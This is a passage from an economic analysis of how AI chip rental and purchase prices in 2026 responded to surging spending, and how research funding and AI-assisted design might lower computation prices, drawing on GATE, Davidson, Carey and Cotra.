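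Another tracker, Ornn, shows larger increases for some chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to calculate that by the autumn H200 rents had risen 160% since January, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives rises since 1 January of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200 and 54% for the H100, but this may be a misreading. Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with a schedule in which a chip loses value evenly over six years, and found them 9% to 143% above it, the same as the lowest and highest figures in the Russian report. The 160% and 120% are therefore safer figures for the change since January.

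The increase was uneven. In the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents in Ornn's data dropped as much as 23% below their January level, while SemiAnalysis recorded rising prices for one-year H100 contracts. On the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment, the B200 reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May, then fell 31% to $4.22 by 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026).

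The German article links the June fall to customers who had used up their AI budgets. Uber, for instance, had spent its 2026 budget by April and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. When the number of chips is fixed, a modest change in demand can raise or lower the rent a lot, so any figure for "the rise in 2026" depends heavily on the two dates it compares.

GPU rental prices were rising again by autumn. On 1 October Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its list prices by 17% for the H100, to $4.50, and by 19% for the B200, to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

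### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the two use different data. The index covers rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and gives more weight to large deals. The advertised median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers and counts each listing equally, however little anyone rents at that price. Large customers usually negotiate, so one would expect the index to be lower.

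The spread for the newer B300 is wider still:

| B300 price per hour | What it is |
|---|---|
| $7.19 | Liquid Compute's index, after the export rule of November |
| $9.50 | Nebius' list price from 1 October |
| $10.85 | "Implied" rental price on 28 November |
| $10–12 | SpaceX's reduced offer for small clusters of Blackwell chips |

The implied price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind it. Contract length, location and the speed of the network between the chips all affect the hourly price, and the four figures don't hold them constant.

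The network matters because the same job can take longer on a cheaper cluster. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* gives a hypothetical example in which a company rents 100 GPUs for 100 hours at $4 per GPU-hour, which costs $40,000. If the rent falls by 10% but the job now takes 120 hours, the bill rises to $43,200, so the customer pays 8% more even though a price index would record a 10% fall.

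Even a perfect index of rents would not give a single price per FLOP. EconoTimes reported rents for 28 November of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200 and $9.52 for the B200. The H200 costs 2.3 times as much to rent as the H100 and has the same arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. The B200 does about 2.3 times the arithmetic of an H100 for 3.2 times the rent, so it provides about 30% less peak arithmetic per dollar. Customers were evidently paying for something other than FLOP, probably mainly memory.

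### Long contracts shield the largest buyers

Customers who signed fixed-price contracts before the rise keep paying the old rate until their contracts end, as 聯合新聞網 points out. During most of 2026, large laboratories and cloud companies reserved nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years. SemiAnalysis concluded that hardly anyone was trading leases of less than three years and that the few deals gave a distorted picture of prices, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

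The rents reported in the news apply to the minority of customers who buy computation late or in small amounts. If five-year contracts expired evenly and capacity didn't grow, a fifth would come up for renewal each year, so a 50% rise in rents would add only 10% to the average bill in the first year.

Existing contracts protect a laboratory less than this suggests, because capacity is growing so fast. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found, about 70% of the capacity at the end of a year is new. Old contracts protect only the capacity a laboratory already has. Surges in spending go mostly towards additional capacity, which the laboratory has to get at current prices unless it also agreed those prices in advance.

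### New hardware and the memory shortage

Workstation cards have public list prices, so they provide the clearest record of how prices for new hardware changed. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for workstations and servers, cost about $8,565 when it came out in March 2025. Nvidia's US online shop listed it at $13,250 earlier in 2026 and later at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. Its price therefore rose 87% during a period when a new chip would normally get cheaper.

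Gaming cards also became more expensive. The Swiss retailer Digitec reports in *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* (2026) that one version of the RTX 5090 cost 2,800 francs in February 2025, just under 3,700 at the start of August 2026 and more than 5,300 by mid-September. Digitec mainly blames the memory shortage. It adds that AI companies may be buying gaming cards because data-centre accelerators have been sold out for months, but the evidence for such purchases is a set of photographs, at least one of which looks AI-generated.

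These increases are probably larger than those for data-centre chips, because cloud companies secure memory and GPUs through long-term agreements and buyers of single cards compete for what is left. But data-centre chips also contain a lot of memory, which makes up $2,880 of the production cost in the earlier breakdown of a B200. If memory prices doubled, each good chip would cost about $3,600 more to make, including the memory lost when packaging fails. This would add 11% to a price of $32,000 if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, and 56% if it kept charging five times its costs.

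The effect reaches rental prices after a delay. Ishan Talathi, who runs the Indian cloud company CloudPe, expects prices for GPU cloud services in India to rise 15–20% over 12 to 18 months unless memory becomes easier to get or other chips become more widely used. CloudPe bought much of its hardware before prices rose.

In China, the supply of Nvidia's chips hardly responds to demand. US export controls ban the sale of its best chips there, and the company has also told cloud partners to limit the share of Chinese customers in new business. A B300 rack worth about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, almost five times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese customers have also ordered more than six million of a weaker card that Nvidia may legally sell them, at least twice as many as the company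 could reportedly make in 2027.

### The fall in November 2026

On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. It cited one executive, at a company that runs AI models for others, who said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* lists the rest of the evidence, most of which points to a smaller decline. Eugene Cheah, the head of Featherless AI, had leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

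SpaceX, which rents out large amounts of computing capacity, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that this brought small customers closer to the far lower bulk rates that Anthropic and Google already had. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease. It was asking around $5 an hour, below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53.

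One cause of the fall in rental prices was a US rule of 16 November that requires data centres in several countries to get a licence for advanced American chips if they serve many Chinese customers. Operators who had bought chips to serve those customers needed other tenants or buyers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale, and that Liquid Compute's rental index for the chip fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) adds that more expensive borrowing and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand for chips.

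Those delays help explain how sellers could have unsold servers while other customers couldn't find capacity. If powered buildings are the scarcest input, servers lose value when there is nowhere to install them, and clusters that are already running become more valuable. On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX saw prices falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, and that prices for large, well-connected blocks were rising significantly. SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s, but only if they were "actually online right now". IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* notes that Musk gave no percentages. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so it has an interest in their price.

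SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia is working with partners to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. The export rule has left about another 300 megawatts without tenants. 华尔街见闻 says that buyers can now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and can negotiate the price.

Weaker demand may also have contributed. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* describes AI companies that rented too much computing power and are reselling the surplus, and cites measurements in which overall spending on AI had stalled. It also cites a TechCrunch article of 3 December in which the main index providers described rental prices as fairly stable. Their data come mostly from neoclouds, but the largest cloud companies account for most of the demand.

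The decline is small compared with the rise that came before it. In the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes, the B300 fell 5.7%, but the B200 rose 4.7%, the H100 2.1% and the H200 14.7%. If B200 rents had fallen 10% from a level 120% above January's, they would still be almost twice as high as in January, and after a 40% fall they would still be about a third higher.

### The shortage of 2023

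The H100 shortage of 2023 came and went with little change in the chip's purchase price. Analysts at the bank UBS found that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips approached 11 months that year and had dropped to three or four months by February 2024, as Knight reported in *Nvidia AI GPU buyers are selling surplus hardware as supply constraints ease*. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 was only 13% cheaper in 2025 than in 2023.

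Buyers therefore experienced much of the shortage as waiting. At the long-run improvement of 41% a year, a buyer who orders a chip at a fixed price and waits 11 months receives it when the same money should buy 37% more computation. After a wait of three and a half months, the same money should buy about 11% more. Measured prices don't include this loss, which is another reason to be careful with the flat stretch in Epoch AI's price-performance series in 2023.

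Prices moved more where buyers had to use unofficial channels. By September 2024 an H100 cost $23,000 to $30,000 in China, well below its peak, and small Chinese cloud companies rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour when the American rate was $10. These figures, from TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*, contrast sharply with the $2.8 million B300 rack. Export controls applied in both 2024 and 2026, so they can't alone account for the high prices of 2026. Demand must also have outgrown the supply that got through.

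The shortage eased while spending was still rising fast. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter it reported in February 2024 was $22.1 billion, up 265% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Some H100 owners were already reselling chips they didn't need. The boom continued after those sales, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the resales of late 2026 as a sign that it is ending.

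In both episodes, prices rose or queues lengthened when demand exceeded what suppliers had planned for, and the pressure eased about a year later. This fits *GATE*'s assumption that the extra cost comes from expanding quickly, whatever the level of spending. The present shortage may last longer because it also involves memory and power, and TrendForce does not expect the memory shortage to ease before 2028.

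### What can be inferred about η

The simplest estimate of η divides the logarithm of the growth in price by the logarithm of the growth in spending. With spending up 70%, a 50% rise in H100 rent gives η = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.7 ≈ 0.8. The rise of about 13% in Silicon Data's B200 rents gives 0.2. The 160% rise in H200 rent gives 1.8, which would mean that the world got less computation by spending more, but companies kept adding chips all year.

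A range this wide shows that the method is wrong. Most of the $700 billion pays for capacity that customers will use later, whereas the rents apply to chips that already exist. η also compares two scenarios on the same date, one with more spending. Without the surge, H100 rents would probably have fallen. If they had followed the 28% annual loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assume for hardware, a rent of $2 in January would have fallen to about $1.65 by August, and the surge would have raised the rent by about 80%, not 50%. Some growth in spending would also have happened without the surge. Both corrections raise the estimate, but large buyers' long contracts lower it, because the average customer paid much less than the quoted rents.

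New chips give a more useful figure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026, while its prices rose by about 6% relative to its production costs. If those costs had stayed the same, η would be ln 1.06 ÷ ln 2.1, or about 0.08. But they rose because memory became more expensive, and a 10% rise would bring η to about 0.2.

This number is still rough, and it probably understates the effect of an unexpected surge in spending. Nvidia's suppliers had planned much of the growth in advance, so they would have delivered more chips in 2026 even if prices had not moved. This means the supply curve shifted outwards during the year, while η depends on the curve's slope. When prices and quantities rise together, demand has grown faster than supply. That fits an upward-sloping supply curve, but it isn't enough to work out how steep the curve is.

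Measuring the slope of the supply curve requires a jump in demand that suppliers neither expected nor caused. The growth in AI use in the spring of 2026 comes closest, but rental prices reacted within weeks, long before anyone could build more. The November export rule is a cleaner shock, but it increased the supply of chips to customers outside China, so the price change reflects how strongly those customers respond to price, not how willing suppliers are to expand.

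The evidence supports a positive η over about a year, close to 1 for chips that already exist and more likely between 0.1 and 0.5 for new ones, although the upper end of that range is a guess. A sudden doubling of spending would therefore probably buy between 1.4 and 1.9 times as much new computation in the first year, rather than twice as much. The 2023 shortage suggests that most of this shortfall disappears within a year or two if suppliers can anticipate the growth in spending.

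## How research spending affects later prices

A surge in orders makes computation more expensive for a year or two, but it also gives chip companies more money for research. According to *GATE*, Nvidia spent $5.3 billion on research in 2022. Its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, have since reached $9.2 billion a quarter, so its research budget has almost certainly grown several-fold.

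If research spending lowers the price of computation, it does so only after a delay, because new chip designs take years to reach production. How far the price then falls depends on how much a given increase in research improves the chips.

### The Jones equation

Economists often link research to progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to fit it to data:

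growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, which for chips can be FLOP per dollar. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes with the number of researchers working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 32% if λ = 0.4, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

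The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology improves. With β = 0.2, the same research team makes progress half as fast once chips are 32 times better, since 32^(−0.2) = 0.5.

For A to grow at a constant rate, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That means λ × growth of I = β × growth of A, which gives

growth of A = r × growth of I, where r = λ/β

Economists call r the returns to research. If research input doubles every ten years (continuous growth of 6.9% a year) and r is 5, hardware efficiency grows by 34.7% a year in the long run, doubling every two years.

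If research input stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. With β = 0.2, the doubling time would lengthen from 2 to 3.4 years over the following decade.

### What a one-time doubling of research buys

If research input doubles overnight and then grows at its old pace, progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. Because chips then improve faster, further ideas become harder to find earlier than they otherwise would, and the growth rate gradually falls back to 34.7% a year. Efficiency stays permanently higher than it would have been.

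From the solution that Erdil and colleagues give for the equation, the gain over the old path after t years is

gain = [2^λ − (2^λ − 1) × e^(−λgt)]^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of research input. The table uses g = 6.9% and r = 5 in both columns.

| Years after the doubling | λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 | λ = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7× | 3.6× |
| 10 | 2.5× | 7.6× |
| 20 | 4.9× | 16× |
| Long run | 32× | 32× |

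The long-run gain is large because doubling research puts the world ten years ahead of schedule, and ten years of progress at this rate is a factor of 32. But the full gain takes many decades to arrive. After ten years, the two columns differ by a factor of three even though r is the same in both. A forecaster who knows r but not λ can therefore predict the long-run effect of extra research much better than its effect on prices in 2030.

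### How many researchers Moore's law came to need

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so Moore's law had held up only because the industry kept hiring more of them.

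Their result also gives a rough value for r. Suppose the 18-fold increase took 45 years and density doubled every two years. The number of researchers then doubled about 4.2 times while density doubled 22.5 times, so density doubled about 5.4 times for each doubling of researchers.

Estimates based on GPUs are similar. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a value of about 5. *GATE* gives the underlying estimate as 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022.

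By this measure, research on computer hardware has had unusually high returns. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at 0.83 for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated that calculation.

The range of 4.3 to 7.1 probably understates the uncertainty for hardware, because r depends on which measure of progress is used. Davidson estimates that cumulative hardware research has recently grown by about 5% a year. At that rate, the trends described earlier imply an r of 4.6 for Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's best-value GPUs (26% a year), 6.9 for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16 bits (41%) and 10.5 for data-centre GPUs at their narrowest number format (69%).

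The estimate of r depends just as much on which research input is used. Erdil and colleagues point out that one can count only the people in a narrow field or everyone in a wider one, and that the narrow count often grows much faster when the field is new. If the relevant input for AI chips grew by 15% a year instead of 5%, the 41% trend would imply an r of only 2.3.

Research uses computation as well as people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates returns to research on AI algorithms by averaging growth in the number of researchers and growth in the computation they use, weighted by spending on each. Suppose a chip designer spends 90% of its research budget on people, whose number grows by 5% a year, and 10% on computation, which grows by 50% a year. Its research input then grows by 9.5% a year, and the r implied by the 41% trend falls from 6.9 to 3.6.

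### Hardware research in Davidson's model

In Davidson's model, FLOP per dollar depends on research spending rather than following a fixed trend. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0.2 in the Jones equation, because A^0.2 then rises in proportion to cumulative research.

When cumulative research grows by 5% a year, FLOP per dollar grows by 25% a year. Davidson assumes that companies and governments will "wake up" to the value of AI. By default, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Spending on hardware research then starts to grow by about 17% a year, a rate Davidson based partly on American defence and space research after the Second World War.

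A growth rate of 17% would eventually raise growth in FLOP per dollar to 85% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But the new money at first adds little to the total built up over decades, so progress speeds up slowly:

| Years after spending speeds up | Yearly research spending compared with old path | Growth in FLOP per dollar | FLOP per dollar compared with old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 25% | 1× |
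| 5 | 1.8× | 42% | 1.5× |
| 10 | 3.3× | 59% | 5.5× |

These figures leave out several parts of the full model that change the result. One is a delay between research and the production of leading chips, since factories may need new equipment first. Another is a penalty for parallel work. According to a comment on *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, the model raises each period's research output to a power before adding it to the total, which has the same effect as a λ below 1. In the model, AI also does a growing share of the research, which speeds up progress.

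The model caps hardware research spending at 1% of world output, which is $1.1 trillion a year with world output at $110 trillion. Spending that starts at $100 billion a year and grows by 17% a year would reach the cap in about 14 years.

This forecast felt a little slow to Davidson, because research spending might suddenly more than double. But the research sector might not be able to use that much money productively. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter post on the model, adds that new hardware engineers may need years of experience before they can contribute to the most advanced work.

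### Dollars and researchers

Doubling a research budget less than doubles the number of researchers, because companies competing for the same specialists bid up their pay. *GATE* accounts for this by assuming that 1% more money produces only 0.35% more research labour. It uses λ = 0.4 for human researchers, based on data from the chess program Stockfish. The λ for money is then 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%.

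The model combines this with a β of 0.077, which is 0.4 divided by Davidson's estimate of 5.2. Returns per dollar are therefore 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or about 1.8. By the formula above, permanently doubling research spending makes hardware 14% more efficient after five years than it would otherwise have been, 28% more efficient after ten years and 3.5 times as efficient in the long run. Research spending would have to grow by about 15% a year to sustain the model's starting rate of progress of 27.5% a year.

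*GATE*'s adjustment for rising pay may be too pessimistic. Davidson's estimate of 5 already describes how FLOP per dollar responded to research spending. If that spending data was not corrected for researchers' pay, *GATE* subtracts the effect of rising pay twice. But the estimate covers a period when research grew slowly. A sudden doubling would probably raise pay more, and would force companies to hire less experienced people.

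*GATE* starts from a rough estimate that the world spends $100 billion a year on hardware research. It takes Intel's research spending of $17.5 billion in 2022, assumes that the second-largest company spends half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much, and so on through 100 companies, and rounds up the total. It allows for the true figure being ten times higher or lower.

### Does research cause the progress?

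Research spending and chip performance have both risen fairly smoothly for decades, so it is hard to separate the effect of research from that of time. The same problem affects Wright's law. Erdil and colleagues recommend checking whether a measure of research explains progress better than a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0), and they write that in practice it often does not.

Tensor cores and shorter number formats came from design work, so λ = 0 is implausible. It would mean that chips would keep improving at the same pace if every chip engineer stopped work. The failure of the test shows that smooth data contain little information about λ. Its value could therefore be well below 1, in which case extra research takes longest to pay off.

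Much of the research behind AI chips also happens elsewhere in the industry. ASML's printing machines, TSMC's manufacturing processes and the memory makers' work all lower the cost of an accelerator, and sales of phones and personal computers have paid for a large part of them. Bloom and colleagues left the falling price of light out of their study for a related reason. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and the researchers could not construct a data series covering all the relevant research.

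AI pays for only part of the hardware research that lowers chip prices, which weakens the link between spending on AI chips and that research. If AI's share is 30%, doubling spending on AI chips raises total research spending by only 30%, even if research budgets keep pace with sales. In *GATE*'s figures for 2022, Intel spent more than three times as much on research as Nvidia did. But AI's share is growing, and since 2022 AI demand has probably begun to help pay for new factories too.

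The table shows the values these assumptions imply for η, the spending elasticity of price, five years after spending on AI chips doubles permanently. It covers only the research channel, and assumes that research budgets grow in proportion to spending, that the first results take two and a half years to reach buyers, and that sellers pass the savings on.

| Returns to research | AI pays for all hardware research | AI pays for 30% |
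|---|---|---|
| r = 5, λ = 1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| r = 5, λ = 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| *GATE*'s values per dollar | −0.1 | −0.04 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for the industry as a whole, and the middle row seems a reasonable central case if AI's share of research continues to rise. If η is between −0.1 and −0.4, doubling AI spending today would make computation about 7% to 24% cheaper in five years than it would otherwise be. The effect grows with time, and η reaches about −1 after ten years if λ = 0.4 and AI spending funds all hardware research.

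Adding these numbers to the learning-curve estimate of about −0.2 would count the results of research twice, because that estimate is based on the whole trend in price-performance, which already includes them.

### Physical limits

Research can't raise efficiency forever. *GATE* caps efficiency at 10^23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, about 100,000 times the starting value. To calculate this limit, it starts from an estimate of how many 4-bit operations conventional chips could ever perform per joule. It then assumes that the price of electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, and it spreads the cost over ten years.

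The starting value uses the H100's 16-bit speed, but the ceiling uses a different number format. By *GATE*'s conversion, a 16-bit ceiling would be about 16 times lower, or roughly 10^22.

The ceiling on efficiency hardly matters for the next decade. In the model, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. If growth starts at 27.5% a year and research exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, efficiency rises 15.6-fold in ten years without a ceiling, 11.5-fold with the higher ceiling and 10.8-fold with the lower one.

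Progress could slow well before then, because the gains from shorter number formats and larger instructions are nearly used up. Past estimates of r include these one-time gains, so they may overstate what the next doubling of research will achieve. If cumulative research kept growing by 5% a year, the rate of 27% a year used earlier to illustrate the coming decade would correspond to an r of 4.8, compared with 6.9 for the trend in Nvidia's data-centre chips.

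Even an r of 4.8 is high by the standards of other fields.

### AI that helps to design chips

AI could speed up research without more engineers. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer code by proposing changes, testing them and building on the best ones. One of its changes removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google's ordinary design software later found the same simplification independently, so this change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

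A smaller circuit would save little money. Silicon accounts for about 3% of the price of Nvidia's B200, so making the silicon 10% cheaper would lower the price by about 0.3% if Nvidia cut it by only the amount saved. The benefit is larger if designers use the freed space for more arithmetic units, provided memory and power can keep up.

Faster design may matter more. OpenAI and Broadcom cut about 21 months from the design time of the Jalapeño chip with help from OpenAI's models. If every company could do the same, each new chip would be up to 1.8 times as good for its price as the one otherwise available at that date, given the 41% annual trend. This is an upper limit because faster design does not make new manufacturing processes or memory arrive sooner. The gain would also occur only once, and progress would then continue at its old rate unless AI also helped engineers find better ideas.

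How far AI can raise that rate depends on the work it can't do. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so that slow tasks hold up the rest. Let s be the share of tasks that AI does, and C the number of times more work it does per dollar than a person. For a moderately strong bottleneck, the model implies that a fixed budget produces progress faster than people alone would by a factor of

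speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/√C)²

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 100 times as cost-effective as people | AI free |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 50% | 3.3× | 4× |
| 90% | 28× | 100× |

Once the tasks AI already does are cheap, extending it to more tasks brings much more benefit than the little gained by making it better at the same ones. In chip development, AI is well suited to software and verification, which make up most of the estimated design cost. But making test chips and improving factory processes involve physical work that takes weeks or months however good the AI is.

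Davidson guessed that hardware research would progress at most about 100 times as fast if AI did all the cognitive work and researchers had no more equipment than before, though he called this a wild guess. The highest figure in the table is the same, but it depends heavily on the assumed strength of the bottleneck. With the strongest possible bottleneck, free AI that did 90% of the tasks would speed up research only tenfold.

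There is no sign yet that AI-assisted design has lowered the price of computation. Most of the gain in price-performance up to the end of 2025 came from the move to Blackwell, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, more than a year before AlphaEvolve. Jalapeño came too late to affect that gain. Even if AI has made new chips somewhat better, the effect would be hard to find in prices until those chips sell in large numbers and the memory shortage eases.

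## What forecasts assume about spending and price

Most forecasts of AI computation multiply separate trends for price and spending, so they leave out the effects of scarcity, production volume and research funding on price. The size of the resulting error depends on how fast spending grows and how far ahead the forecast extends.

### Carey's affordability limit

In 2018 OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey asked how long anyone could afford this growth. Carey estimated that the largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. Carey set the upper limit on spending for an experiment at $200 billion, or 1% of US output, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak. For the price of computation, Carey used two trends from AI Impacts, in which the price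 falls by a factor of ten every 4 or every 12 years.

A doubling every 3.5 months is a tenfold increase every 0.969 years, or 1.032 factors of ten a year. With the faster price trend, cheaper hardware offsets 0.25 of those factors each year, and spending has to supply the rest. Growth from $10 million to $200 billion is 4.30 factors of ten, so the money runs out after

4.30 ÷ (1.032 − 0.25) ≈ 5.5 years

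With the slower price trend, it runs out after 4.5 years. Carey's answers were slightly longer, 6.0 and 4.9 years, because a footnote mistakenly subtracts the yearly fall in price from 0.969, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of from 1.032, the number of tenfold increases per year.

Carey's calculation sets η, the spending elasticity of price, to zero. For other values, the time until the limit is 5.5 × (1 − η) years:

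| η | Years until an experiment costs $200 billion |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 5.5 |
| +0.2 | 4.4 |

The table exaggerates the effect, because η applies to spending by all buyers, and that total is unlikely to grow 20,000-fold just because spending on one experiment does. If total spending grew 100-fold, the limit would come after 6.0 years at η = −0.2 and after 5.0 years at +0.2. The 5.0-year figure seems more likely, because spending on the experiment would have to grow sixfold every year, and growth that fast tends to cause shortages long before research or production experience can lower prices.

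Carey also considered specialised hardware that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper than the price trend implied. Such hardware would extend the growth by only 3 to 4 years, because demand for computation grows tenfold in less than a year.

Carey set the spending limit for private companies at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. With the error corrected, companies would reach that limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a congressional hearing that the growth would continue for another five years with proven hardware, which Carey called a bold prediction.

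Carey described the results as upper bounds, and growth slowed much earlier than these. At the old pace, the largest experiment would have passed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2020, more than four years before Grok-3 became the first model to do so.

### An early dispute about who pays for better chips

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Carey, questioned whether AI chips would get cheaper at all. Ordinary computers had become cheap because a huge consumer market paid for better chips. AI chips had no such market, so the leading AI companies would probably have to pay most of the development cost themselves.

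A commenter disagreed, arguing that if AI companies were willing to pay for huge numbers of processors, manufacturers would build more factories, and the cost per chip might even fall as they gained experience. This would make η negative, provided that the industry planned well for the growth. The post's author conceded that Carey's price trend described general-purpose chips and that AI chips would probably improve faster for a while.

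The commenter was right that AI could become a large enough market to pay for its own chips, since research and other operating expenses are now only 8% of Nvidia's revenue. Neither side discussed the seller's margin.

### Cotra's 144-fold gain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimates when somebody could afford to train an AI system that transforms the economy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which raises FLOP per dollar by 32% a year. She also assumed that the price would level off after a millionfold improvement, which would take 50 years at a constant rate.

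For the first 20 years or so, Cotra also listed where the gains might come from. Lennart Heim gives the list in *Transformative AI and Compute*:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 |
| Chip companies spread research costs over a longer time | 2 |
| Buyers keep each chip for longer | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
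| Total | 144 |

If the price halved every 2.5 years, as forecast, the gain over 20 years would be 256-fold. The gain from the list is smaller by a factor of 1.8, which is equivalent to the price halving every 2.8 years.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for the factor of six. A factor of two comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The remaining factor of three comes from moving data more cheaply, for example by placing memory closer to the arithmetic units. Cotra put moving data at 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. Cutting that share to match the cost of the arithmetic would lower the total cost by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5, so a factor of three requires moving data to cost less than the arithmetic.

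The 8-bit gain came almost immediately, with the H100 in 2022. Nvidia has since added 4-bit arithmetic, which isn't on Cotra's list. The factor of three for transistors looks cautious, since Dally attributes a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing in a single decade.

The last three factors together give an eightfold gain, and they depend mainly on chips becoming a mature product. A company can spread research costs over more years of sales only if it replaces its designs less often. A chip that stays competitive for eight years instead of four does twice as much work for its purchase price, but this also requires slower innovation.

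More spending could therefore delay them. In the present boom, companies are trying to release new designs every year, which makes older chips obsolete sooner. Only the last factor includes a direct benefit from larger volumes, and Cotra's figure of two also covers specialisation and optimisation.

The first two factors on the list depend on continued innovation, so the savings from maturity would have to come later. If technical progress stalled early, those savings would start sooner and partly offset the lost progress, so the total is less sensitive to the pace of innovation than it first appears.

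In the earlier H100 example, an eightfold fall in the cost of hardware and building would make computation only 5.4 times cheaper, because electricity would cost as much as before. Heim expects that energy could become the largest cost once innovation stalls.

### Was 2.5 years too fast?

Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's price trend was too optimistic, because prices had halved only about every 3.5 years in the previous decade. Cotra knew this but expected faster progress, because the older, quicker trend had continued through several changes of technology and because Nvidia's A100 was a large improvement on the V100. Barnett found both reasons weak. He expected halving times of three to four years or longer, and saw only a 20% chance that progress would clearly speed up within 20 years and keep that pace for another 30.

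The difference between these rates becomes very large over the decades that Cotra's forecast covers:

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 25 years |
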